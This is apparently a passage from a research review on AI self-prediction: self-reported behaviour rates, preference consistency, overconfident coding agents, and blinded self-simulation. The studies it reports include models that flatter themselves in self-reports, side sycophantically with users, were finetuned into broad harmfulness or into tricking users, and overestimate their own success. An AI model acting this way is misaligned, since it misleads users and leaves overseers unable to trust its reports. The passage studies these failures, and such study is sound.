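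Part of the reason may be that models treat a question about themselves as a request to state a policy, and a question about a typical AI assistant as a request for an estimate. When asked "Would you change your answer?", a model can reply "I would not" and put the rate at zero. In one comparison of wordings, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. Models also gave lower rates for themselves when the question made the behavior sound worse. A small Gemini model put its rate of chasing exam points at 75% on average, but said 0% when a fuller description made clear that this meant choosing the wrong answer for points.

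The models may also have accurate self-knowledge that they don't report. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for sensitive topics, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Half the lists include the sensitive item, and the difference between the average counts gives the share of respondents it applies to, without revealing any individual's answer. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with the models' behaviour, so the method didn't uncover any accurate self-knowledge the models may have been withholding.

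When an agent compares two versions of itself, the errors that flatter it may not cancel out. For example, a coding agent might ask how often one version would "submit a patch without checking it" and how often the other would "submit a patch". The first question describes worse behavior, so the agent would probably underestimate the frequency more for that version.

### Preferences as a guide to behaviour

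An agent could ask itself what it prefers, rather than how often it does something, and infer its behaviour from the answer. Researchers distinguish stated preferences, which a model reports when asked in the abstract, from revealed preferences, which they infer from its choices in concrete cases.

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) had five frontier models choose between pairs of donation recipients, drawn from a set of 72. In separate conversations, the models then advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The rank correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the recipients less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

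The link weakened when the preference had to affect how well a model worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they compared only ten recipients on 69 tasks and could have missed a small effect.

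"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so a consistent model will answer them alike without predicting anything. Consistency also explains why the utility rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) predicted seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes with 94.4% accuracy, since the rankings were fitted to other choices of the same kind. Slama and colleagues also don't report how well one model's preferences predict another's advice. If models have similar preferences, those predictions would be accurate too. Blandfort and Pawar criticize earlier work on stated preferences for lacking this kind of baseline.

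Preferences transfer less well to a different kind of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the moves did. This gap is in the same direction as the flattering bias, but it could also arise because the games are harder to play well.

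Some of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers derived each model's stated ranking from direct comparisons of two values, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the direct comparisons, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so almost always, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

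The model's behaviour in the dilemmas was identical in the first two cases. Forcing it to choose had filled its stated ranking with weak preferences, so the low correlation was partly due to how the questions were asked. A high correlation obtained by allowing neutral answers is also limited, because it covers only the comparisons where the model stated a preference. Across the 24 models, the share of neutral answers to the direct comparisons ranged from 48% to 100%.

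Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This made many models' choices match their rankings less closely, and it did so consistently for the Claude models. Adding a description of itself to its own prompt may therefore not make an agent behave more like that description.

### Training a model on its own record

Models don't start out knowing their own tendencies, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach them to models. They wanted a tendency on which models differ, and chose the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They finetuned four models to predict, from a few questions of one kind, how many out of 100 such questions they would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate measured for that model.

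Finetuning also changed how the models answered the questions themselves. A trained model's predictions can therefore be compared with its new behaviour or with the old behaviour it learned from. On 40 categories of question held out from training, the correlations were:

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in the gap itself |
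|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting this tendency. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's predictions partly describe its behaviour before training, and they give Llama, whose behaviour changed most, as the main example. The correlations support this for Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new, but not for Llama, whose predictions fitted its new behaviour better. The overall level of Llama's predictions could still be out of date, since a correlation doesn't measure level, but the predictions had largely followed the change in which categories were high or low. Training again on the new behaviour would change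 the behaviour again.

The benefit hardly extended beyond the kind of question in the training examples. Gemma's predictions of its own discrimination improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma based on the other models' average behaviour also improved, by 0.12. Finetuning had made Gemma more like the other models, and so easier to predict even without self-knowledge. Subtracting the 0.12 leaves 0.29 that may be self-knowledge. For the other three models, the remainder was between 0.07 and 0.14. Predictions of pushback and exam accuracy did not improve consistently.

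### Why a rate may be harder to predict than a reply

These results are consistent with Binder and colleagues' success in training models to predict single replies, because a model can learn to predict its next reply without getting much better at predicting its general tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training, Llama's accuracy on properties of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the two models' scores for predicting their rates from a description rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 and from +0.13 to +0.20, respectively.

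Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. A single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network, already contains much of what determines the next reply, so finetuning only has to connect this information to the answer. A rate across situations depends on what the weights would do with many different prompts, so no single forward pass contains it. Finetuning can therefore only teach the model to memorise a fact, such as "on questions like these I say yes 83 times in 100", which doesn't help it with other kinds of question.

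This explains well why models fail when given a description, but less well why they fail when given the exact test items. With the exact items, the model made a separate prediction for each one and the researchers averaged them, so the model never had to produce a rate across situations. Training on single replies should have helped here, yet Llama's correlation rose only from +0.45 to +0.50, and Qwen3-30B's from +0.23 to +0.24. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the remaining obstacle is the randomness of the model's behaviour on each item. The items also require more than predicting the second word of a reply. To predict whether it would give way, a model has to imagine its first answer, the user's objection and its response to that objection. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on this kind of question, even after training.

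Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly, but Blandfort and Pawar propose several ways to do so. One is to show a model all the items at once and ask for the overall rate. If the difficulty lies in combining many cases, the model should do worse than when it takes the items one by one. Another is to look for the rates in the model's activations, which would show whether the model lacks the information or has it but can't put it into words.

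### Models that describe what they were trained to do

Some models can correctly describe their general tendencies without having been trained to describe themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it, and the models could then name it. One model finetuned on insecure code could state that it wrote insecure code. Lindsey cites another of their models, which learned to make risky choices between lotteries and described itself as risk-seeking when asked.

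Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this effect. They froze the model's weights and trained a small addition to one layer. If W is the layer's original weight matrix and x its input, the output becomes

h = Wx + αBAx

In the smallest version, A is a single row of numbers, B is a single column, and α is a fixed scale. Ax is then one number, so the addition can only shift the layer's output along the direction B, by an amount that depends on the input. Models trained with only this addition could still describe themselves. The model trained on risky choices did so correctly in 100% of its answers, and the one trained on insecure code in 85%. Models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word were right about their aim in 56% to 66% of answers.

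Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the trained addition with a vector that was the same for every input, and got nearly the same results. Using the risk-taking vector for descriptions of insecure code, or the reverse, helped little, and at most 22% of answers were correct. So training had not activated a general ability in the models to describe themselves.

A constant vector would also reconcile these successes with Blandfort and Pawar's explanation. If a tendency consists of the same vector added in every forward pass, that vector is present when the model answers a question about itself as well as when it chooses lotteries. A model that gives way more often in law than in chemistry has no single vector that would let it report this difference.

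But a push towards risk might also make the model answer "risk" without describing itself. In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model to say in a single word whether it preferred risk or safety. Asking the same model what AI agents in general prefer would help to tell whether it was describing itself or was just more likely to say "risk", but they don't report asking this.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey summarises, is harder to explain away. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to the attributes of each option. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and practice improved their reports. They couldn't have worked out random weights from general knowledge of AI systems, and pushing a single word into every answer wouldn't produce a whole set of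 correct weights.

A model's self-descriptions can also track repeated changes in its behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after finetuning on seemingly innocuous examples. These models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models had, and their ratings reverted after further training made them safe again. But each version was rating tendencies it already had, so the ratings are not evidence that a model can predict how finetuning will change it.

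## Can an agent predict its own success or failure?

An agent needs to know whether it can do a task before taking it on. A forecast of ability is easier to check than a self-report about conduct, because a coding task usually comes with tests. But an agent can make such a forecast without self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so an agent can predict its own failure by recognising that a task is hard.

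### Two ways for a forecast to go wrong

Suppose a client offers the coding agent contracts that pay $1 if its code passes the tests and cost it $1 if the code fails. Declining is free. If the agent's chance of success is p, a contract is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so the agent should accept whenever p is above 0.5.

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success on a contract at 0.7 when the true chance is 0.4. It calculates an expected gain of 0.70 − 0.30 = $0.40 and accepts, but on average it loses 0.60 − 0.40 = $0.20. A similar error about declining can't offset this one, because the agent correctly values declining at exactly $0.

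An agent can also lose money, or fail to earn any, without being overconfident. In this invented example, three agents would each solve the first two of five tasks and fail the rest:

| Agent | Task 1 (solved) | Task 2 (solved) | Task 3 (failed) | Task 4 (failed) | Task 5 (failed) | Average forecast | AUROC | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.5 | $0 |
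| B | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 85% | 1 | −$1 |
| C | 80% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 1 | $2 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated and declines every task. Agent B ranks the tasks correctly, but its forecasts are 45 points too high on average, so it accepts all five. Anyone with a record of B's forecasts and results could easily correct this by telling it to accept only tasks with forecasts above 87%, and it would then earn as much as C. No such correction would help A, because its forecasts contain no information about which tasks it can do. A lacks discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, which AUROC measures.

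### Forecasts for short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both properties on the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each task and separately attempted it. The researchers warned them in the prompt that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. They also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model might otherwise use it to solve the task and then report the result as a forecast.

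Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information about which tasks they would solve. Larger and newer models were not generally better on either measure, except among the Claude models, where overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability and AUROC appeared to rise. Their AUROC started low, however, and for most of them it was still lower than that of several Llama and GPT models.

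These results don't show where the discrimination came from. Barkan and colleagues scored each model's forecasts only against its own results. If Llama's forecasts predicted GPT's successes as well as Llama's own, knowledge of which tasks are hard would be enough to explain the discrimination.

### Learning from failed contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row on the terms above. The model kept its earlier offers, decisions, code and results in context, and the researchers prompted it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They drew the tasks at random from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used all 512 (2⁹) possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The later models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got slightly modified sequences. Half of the contracts were solvable, so accepting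 all of them would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After eight contracts, every model still expected to succeed on more than half of the tasks.

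Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling the contracts apart, since its AUROC did not improve. This is possible because the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

An agent that accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract. It can raise its earnings to 15 cents per contract just by requiring a higher forecast of success before it accepts, which lowers those rates to 65% and 35%.

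Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people became less overconfident after doing badly, while chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. The Sonnet models did better, at least when the prompt reported every failure and told them to learn from it. But the contracts can't show that the models learned about themselves in particular, because the sequences left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. Those are the only tasks where a model could predict better by knowing itself than by knowing which tasks are hard for models in general.

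Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models decided badly or merely forecast badly. For each level of profit so far, they looked for the forecast threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models were therefore roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but their decisions were worse than they could have been because those probabilities were too high.

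The thresholds also imply how much a model values its winnings. At the threshold t, a rational agent with profit w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u satisfies

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, an agent that has earned nothing so far and has a threshold of 0.7 has u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore matters about 2.3 times as much to it as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk-averse in this way, which helps explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts led to a large drop in the contracts it accepted.

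The evidence of rationality is weaker than it looks, though. Barkan and colleagues count it in the models' favour that every utility function rises with profit, but rearranging the equation gives

t × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

Each extra dollar must therefore add utility if the one before it did, and setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 ensures that one of them does. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would pass this test. The consistent thresholds are evidence, but the models wrote the forecast and the decision in a single line, forecast first, so they could have fit the decision to the forecast. The prompt also told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could by itself have pushed the thresholds above 50%.

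### Forecasts during a longer task

An agent might be expected to forecast better once it has read the code and tried a few things. For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on SWE-bench Verified with up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new forecast after each call. (OpenAI later found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, so the models may have been right about some of their apparent failures.)

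Most of the models did not improve as expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they went on to fail, but it also rose gradually on the failed tasks. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

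Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. They separated the forecaster from the worker. One instance of a model did the task, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success from whatever the researchers let it see. Before the run, it could read the issue and the project's files but not execute anything. During the run, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either with an ordinary request for an estimate or with an instruction to look for bugs first. The average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets, were:

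| Model | Tasks solved | Before the run | Ordinary review | Review for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but estimated, on average, a 77% chance that its finished patches were correct. Its estimates before the run were close to 100% for every task, so they barely distinguished one task from another.

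All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the run than in an ordinary review of the patch. The differences could be chance because there were so few successes. Claude's AUROC of 0.64, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the run, the forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent couldn't look up. The reviewer thought the patch's logic seemed sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

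Confidence fell during the run, whereas the Sonnet models' had risen. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate. The drop didn't help identify failing runs, since it averaged 46 points on runs that succeeded and 38 on runs that failed. An agent that used it to decide when to quit would have abandoned runs that were going to succeed at least as readily. Gemini's forecasts did become more informative during the run, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, but they were still 45 points too high at the last check. It isn't clear why the two studies found opposite trends. Barkan's agents judged their own work in progress, while Kaddour's forecasters read another instance's work and were told to watch for signs of confusion, but the models and tasks also differed.

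### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered each one's average forecast by 12 to 15 points. For example, one patch that failed had added a new identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

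If a model is overconfident, lowering its forecasts brings them closer to the truth even when the bug search has found nothing. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop on patches that worked with the drop on patches that didn't. For GPT the two were nearly equal, at 11 and 12 points. It had become more pessimistic about all patches, and fitting a simple curve from its ordinary forecasts to the actual success rates gave much better calibration than the bug search did. Gemini lowered its forecasts by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. These differences would mean that the two models got better at telling good patches from bad ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

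Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models are overconfident in finished patches because of a bias toward their own work, by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini estimated 91% for GPT's and 72% for its own. Both models were too optimistic about both sets of patches. Gemini also distinguished good patches from bad about as well for GPT's work as for its own (0.55 and 0.57). This gives no sign of privileged access to its own work, but 25 tasks were unlikely to reveal any.

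### Training confidence on results

None of these models was specially trained to forecast its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to do this. In the main experiment, the agent attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated text world, for up to 30 steps. At every step, it wrote an action and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 that the whole attempt would succeed.

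During training, the agent attempted each task six times. Hathidara labelled every step of an attempt with its final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and rewarded the stated confidence c with

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

An agent maximizes this reward on average by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.84 on average and saying 50% earns 0.75. A forecast that differs from the true probability by d lowers the average reward by d². The training also rewarded success and included a small term to keep the confidences away from the ends of the scale or spread them out. Hathidara compared four variants with a control that rewarded only success and the correct format.

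Calibration improved. With forecasts grouped into ten bands, the average gap between confidence and actual success rate fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. But Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came simply from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that said 5.7% at every step would be almost perfectly calibrated, like agent A in the invented table.

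Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the variant. This AUROC compares steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones, including attempts at different tasks, so it can be high even if the agent can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

For example, suppose an agent solves an easy task in five of six attempts and a hard one in one of six. It states 80% confidence on every attempt at the easy task and 20% on every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each success with each failure gives 36 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 25 pairs, the failure does in one, and the two are tied in 10. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 30/36, or 0.83. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The 0.83 reflects only the difference between the tasks,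 because the agent's confidence doesn't vary with how an attempt is going.

Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC between tasks and within tasks separately. Over the first three steps, between-task AUROC was already 0.83 before training and reached 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards. Within-task AUROC started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66, and no variant improved significantly on the untrained agent. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC in advance as the measure of success, and no variant succeeded by that measure.

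The training mainly taught the agent to recognise hard tasks sooner. Before training, the agent stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks when run without random sampling. After training, its first-step confidence predicted success across tasks with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, but was still no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. This is partly because, when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of all six, including the first. The agent learns that the task is hard, but has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

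Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agent's confidence did. Hathidara scored each step by its position alone, with earlier steps counting as more likely to succeed, and got an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the trained agents' attempts, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for their confidence. Step count does well because successful attempts end early and failed ones run longer. If a success takes 10 steps and a failure takes 30, two thirds of the failed steps come later than any successful one, and this alone gives an AUROC of 0.83. In the first three steps, step count's AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. An agent's confidence late in an attempt is therefore evidence of insight only if it predicts success better than step count does.

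In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But the three-step average was still only 0.51, and the control without a calibration reward reached 0.52. Hathidara could not separate the effect of better confidence estimates from that of the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

Recognising hard tasks helps an agent choose which ones to attempt. In ALFWorld, keeping only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence raised the success rate from 20% to 36%, though this worked equally well before training. Recognising hard tasks helps much less with deciding whether to run the test suite before submitting. A hard bug lowers the agent's chance of success whether or not it runs the tests, and the agent needs to know how much running them would change that chance.

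## Imagining a decision made with different information, and asking a copy instead

After reading a user's complaint about its patch, a coding agent might try to work out how it would have judged the patch without the complaint. It can try to imagine that judgment, or it can send a fresh copy of the model everything except the complaint and ask for its judgment. The copy has the same weights and settings as the agent and differs only in its context. Researchers have mostly compared the two methods on simpler decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

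### Deciding as if one didn't know

Christian and Mazor gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, 65 short scenarios that each end in a yes-or-no decision about a person, where "yes" is always better for that person. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". A model's answer to one of these is its blinded answer, and the experiment tests whether the model can reproduce that answer when the prompt includes the person's race and gender.

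They measured the answers in logits. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

A logit difference of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and a difference of 1.34 means that "yes" is 3.8 times as likely as "no". When the models were simply asked for an answer, stating race and gender moved Qwen's answers by an average of 1.34 logits and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. If both answers started out equally likely, shifts of that size toward "yes" would raise its probability to 79% and 98%.

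Christian and Mazor then tried four instructions that might bring the answers back. The average distances from the blinded answer, in logits, were:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Think only about the redacted scenario | 3.81 | 7.25 |

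For the last row, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had written it, and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and directly asking for a counterfactual answer moved them furthest.

Distance from the blinded answer doesn't measure discrimination. Suppose the blinded answer is 0, and a model gives +1 to one applicant and −1 to an otherwise identical applicant of another race. If an instruction moves both to +5, the discrimination is gone, but each answer is now 5 logits from the blinded one instead of 1. The actual results were similar. The first three instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black applicants, and the redacted scenario left no significant differences.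 But the question about not knowing made the models much more likely to say "yes", especially where their blinded answer was "no".

The models could also overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits when asked directly for a decision. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits. A model that tries to offset a bias ends up with the opposite bias if it overestimates how large the original one is.

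A large distance in logits can correspond to a small change in behaviour. A model that moves from +5 to +10.46 has shifted by 5.46 logits, but its probability of saying "yes" has only risen from 99.3% to 99.997%. The wording of the question may also account for some of the distance, since "if you didn't know the gender or race" could push a model towards "yes" by itself. Putting the same question to the blinded version, which doesn't have that information, would separate the effect of the wording from a failure to imagine not knowing. Whatever the cause, an agent that relies on the answer gets a wrong one.

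People also find it hard to set knowledge aside, but they can do it well enough to play a game. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as though they hadn't seen it. They resembled players who really hadn't seen the solution, both in how many guesses they needed and in how uncertainty affected the time they took to decide. Resembling other players is a looser standard than the one for the models, which had to match a particular answer in every scenario.

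### Calling a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor next gave both models a tool for calling themselves, named `run_counterfactual_simulation`. According to its description, the tool runs a fresh instance of exactly the same model version, so that the model can test how it would respond without the previous context. Its only input is the prompt for the copy.

In one case, GPT-4.1 had to say what it would have decided about a photographer's submission if it hadn't known the photographer's race and gender. It wrote a prompt that described the submission but left out both facts. The surrounding program sent this prompt to a copy of GPT-4.1 that saw nothing else, then added the copy's reply to the original conversation. GPT-4.1 still knew the photographer's race and gender when it read the reply and gave its own answer, and it was free to reject what the copy had said.

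The models seldom used the tool unless the instructions gave them a reason to. With no instruction about bias, Qwen never called a copy and GPT-4.1 called one in 3% of cases. The instruction to ignore race and gender raised these rates to 30% for Qwen and 24% for GPT-4.1, and the question about not knowing raised them to 8% and 35%. The instruction not to discriminate had almost no effect (1% and 0%), perhaps because it doesn't mention ignorance.

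The models often failed to blind the copy completely. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, while Qwen stated race in 7 to 8% of its calls and gender in 10 to 16%. Both models more often left in "he" or "she", which appeared in 33% of GPT-4.1's calls after the instruction to ignore race and gender, and in 18% after the question about not knowing them. For Qwen the figures were 78% and 65%. Sometimes a model sent the copy the facts of the case but left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

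These failures compound. After the question about not knowing, GPT-4.1 called a copy in 35% of cases and left gendered pronouns out of 82% of those calls, so it made a call without gendered pronouns in only about 29% of all cases. After the instruction to ignore race and gender, Qwen did so in about 7%.

To find out what models do with a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the calls themselves. They put a correctly redacted call into the conversation, followed by a reply of either "Yes" or "No", and measured how likely the model then was to say "yes". Let q be the probability that the blinded copy says "yes", a the probability that the model says "yes" after the copy has done so, and b the probability that it says "yes" after the copy has said "no". Then

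P(yes) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the copy outputs "yes" 80% of the time, and the model outputs "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" from the copy and 10% of the time after a "no". The model's overall probability of "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78%, close to the copy's 80%.

Both models mostly deferred to the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were asked the plain question, and no significant preference for any group remained. But the researchers measured success by closeness to the blinded answer, and they had just given the model a blinded answer. The result therefore shows that these models will usually accept a copy's verdict, but not that they can obtain a good one without help. Judging by their own calls, they were poor at that.

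### Overriding the copy to please the user

The same method applies to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. Here the model has to ignore which party in a dispute is the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, which gave 240 prompts.

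Moving the label "my side" from one party to the other shifted Qwen's answer towards the newly labelled party by an average of 16.10 logits, and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. If the two accounts were otherwise equally persuasive, shifts of this size would make Qwen side with the user more than 99.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 99% of the time, whichever party the user was. In a minority of disputes, however, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

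Instructions had little effect on Qwen's shift, which stayed above 11 logits. Most of them reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced another overcorrection, a bias of 5.94 logits against the user.

The models also made poor use of the tool here. Qwen almost never called a copy. GPT-4.1 did in about 20 to 70% of cases, most often when it had no instruction to set the user's identity aside. Its calls often lacked necessary information. Christian and Mazor therefore again supplied the calls, renaming the parties to, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q".

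GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as its blinded copy in 79% of cases. The rate was 83% when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it had sided with the other party. For Qwen, the published figures are 85% overall, 94% when the copy had sided with the user and 89% when it hadn't. These three figures can't all be correct for the same cases, because an overall rate must lie between the two rates it combines. One of them may be a misprint, or the overall rate may cover a different set of prompts. Qwen's split rates, like GPT-4.1's, are higher when the copy had sided with the user, and the difference was statistically significant under most of the instructions.

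Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they sometimes sided with the user despite being told to set the user's identity aside and having seen what they would say without knowing who the user was. This conclusion is too strong. GPT-4.1 overrode the copy in 24% of cases where the copy had sided against the user, but also in 17% of cases where the copy had sided with the user. Flattery can't explain the second group, because those overrides went against the user. Only the 7-point difference between the two rates depends on who the user is, and for Qwen the difference is 5 points.

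An ordinary bias that the model knows nothing about could also produce that difference. Suppose the user's identity adds a small amount u to the log odds of siding with the user, and the copy's verdict adds or subtracts a larger amount v:

- when the copy sided with the user, the log odds are u + v
- when the copy sided with the other party, they are u − v

The values u = 0.22 and v = 1.37 fit GPT-4.1's two rates. On this account, the copy's verdict offsets most of the original pull towards the user but leaves a little. The calculation doesn't require the model to represent its bias, let alone intend it.

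The model may also have had good reasons to override. The researchers supplied both possible verdicts for each dispute, including ones the real copy would rarely have given. A model that rejects such a verdict might be judging the dispute on its merits. One could check this by showing the copy's verdict to a second version that also doesn't know which party is the user. If that version overrode the verdict about 20% of the time, most of the overriding would have nothing to do with the user.

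The procedure does leave a useful record. The transcript includes both the call and the reply, so anyone can see that the model overrode its copy, though they can't determine why from the transcript.

### Finding the smallest change that flips a decision

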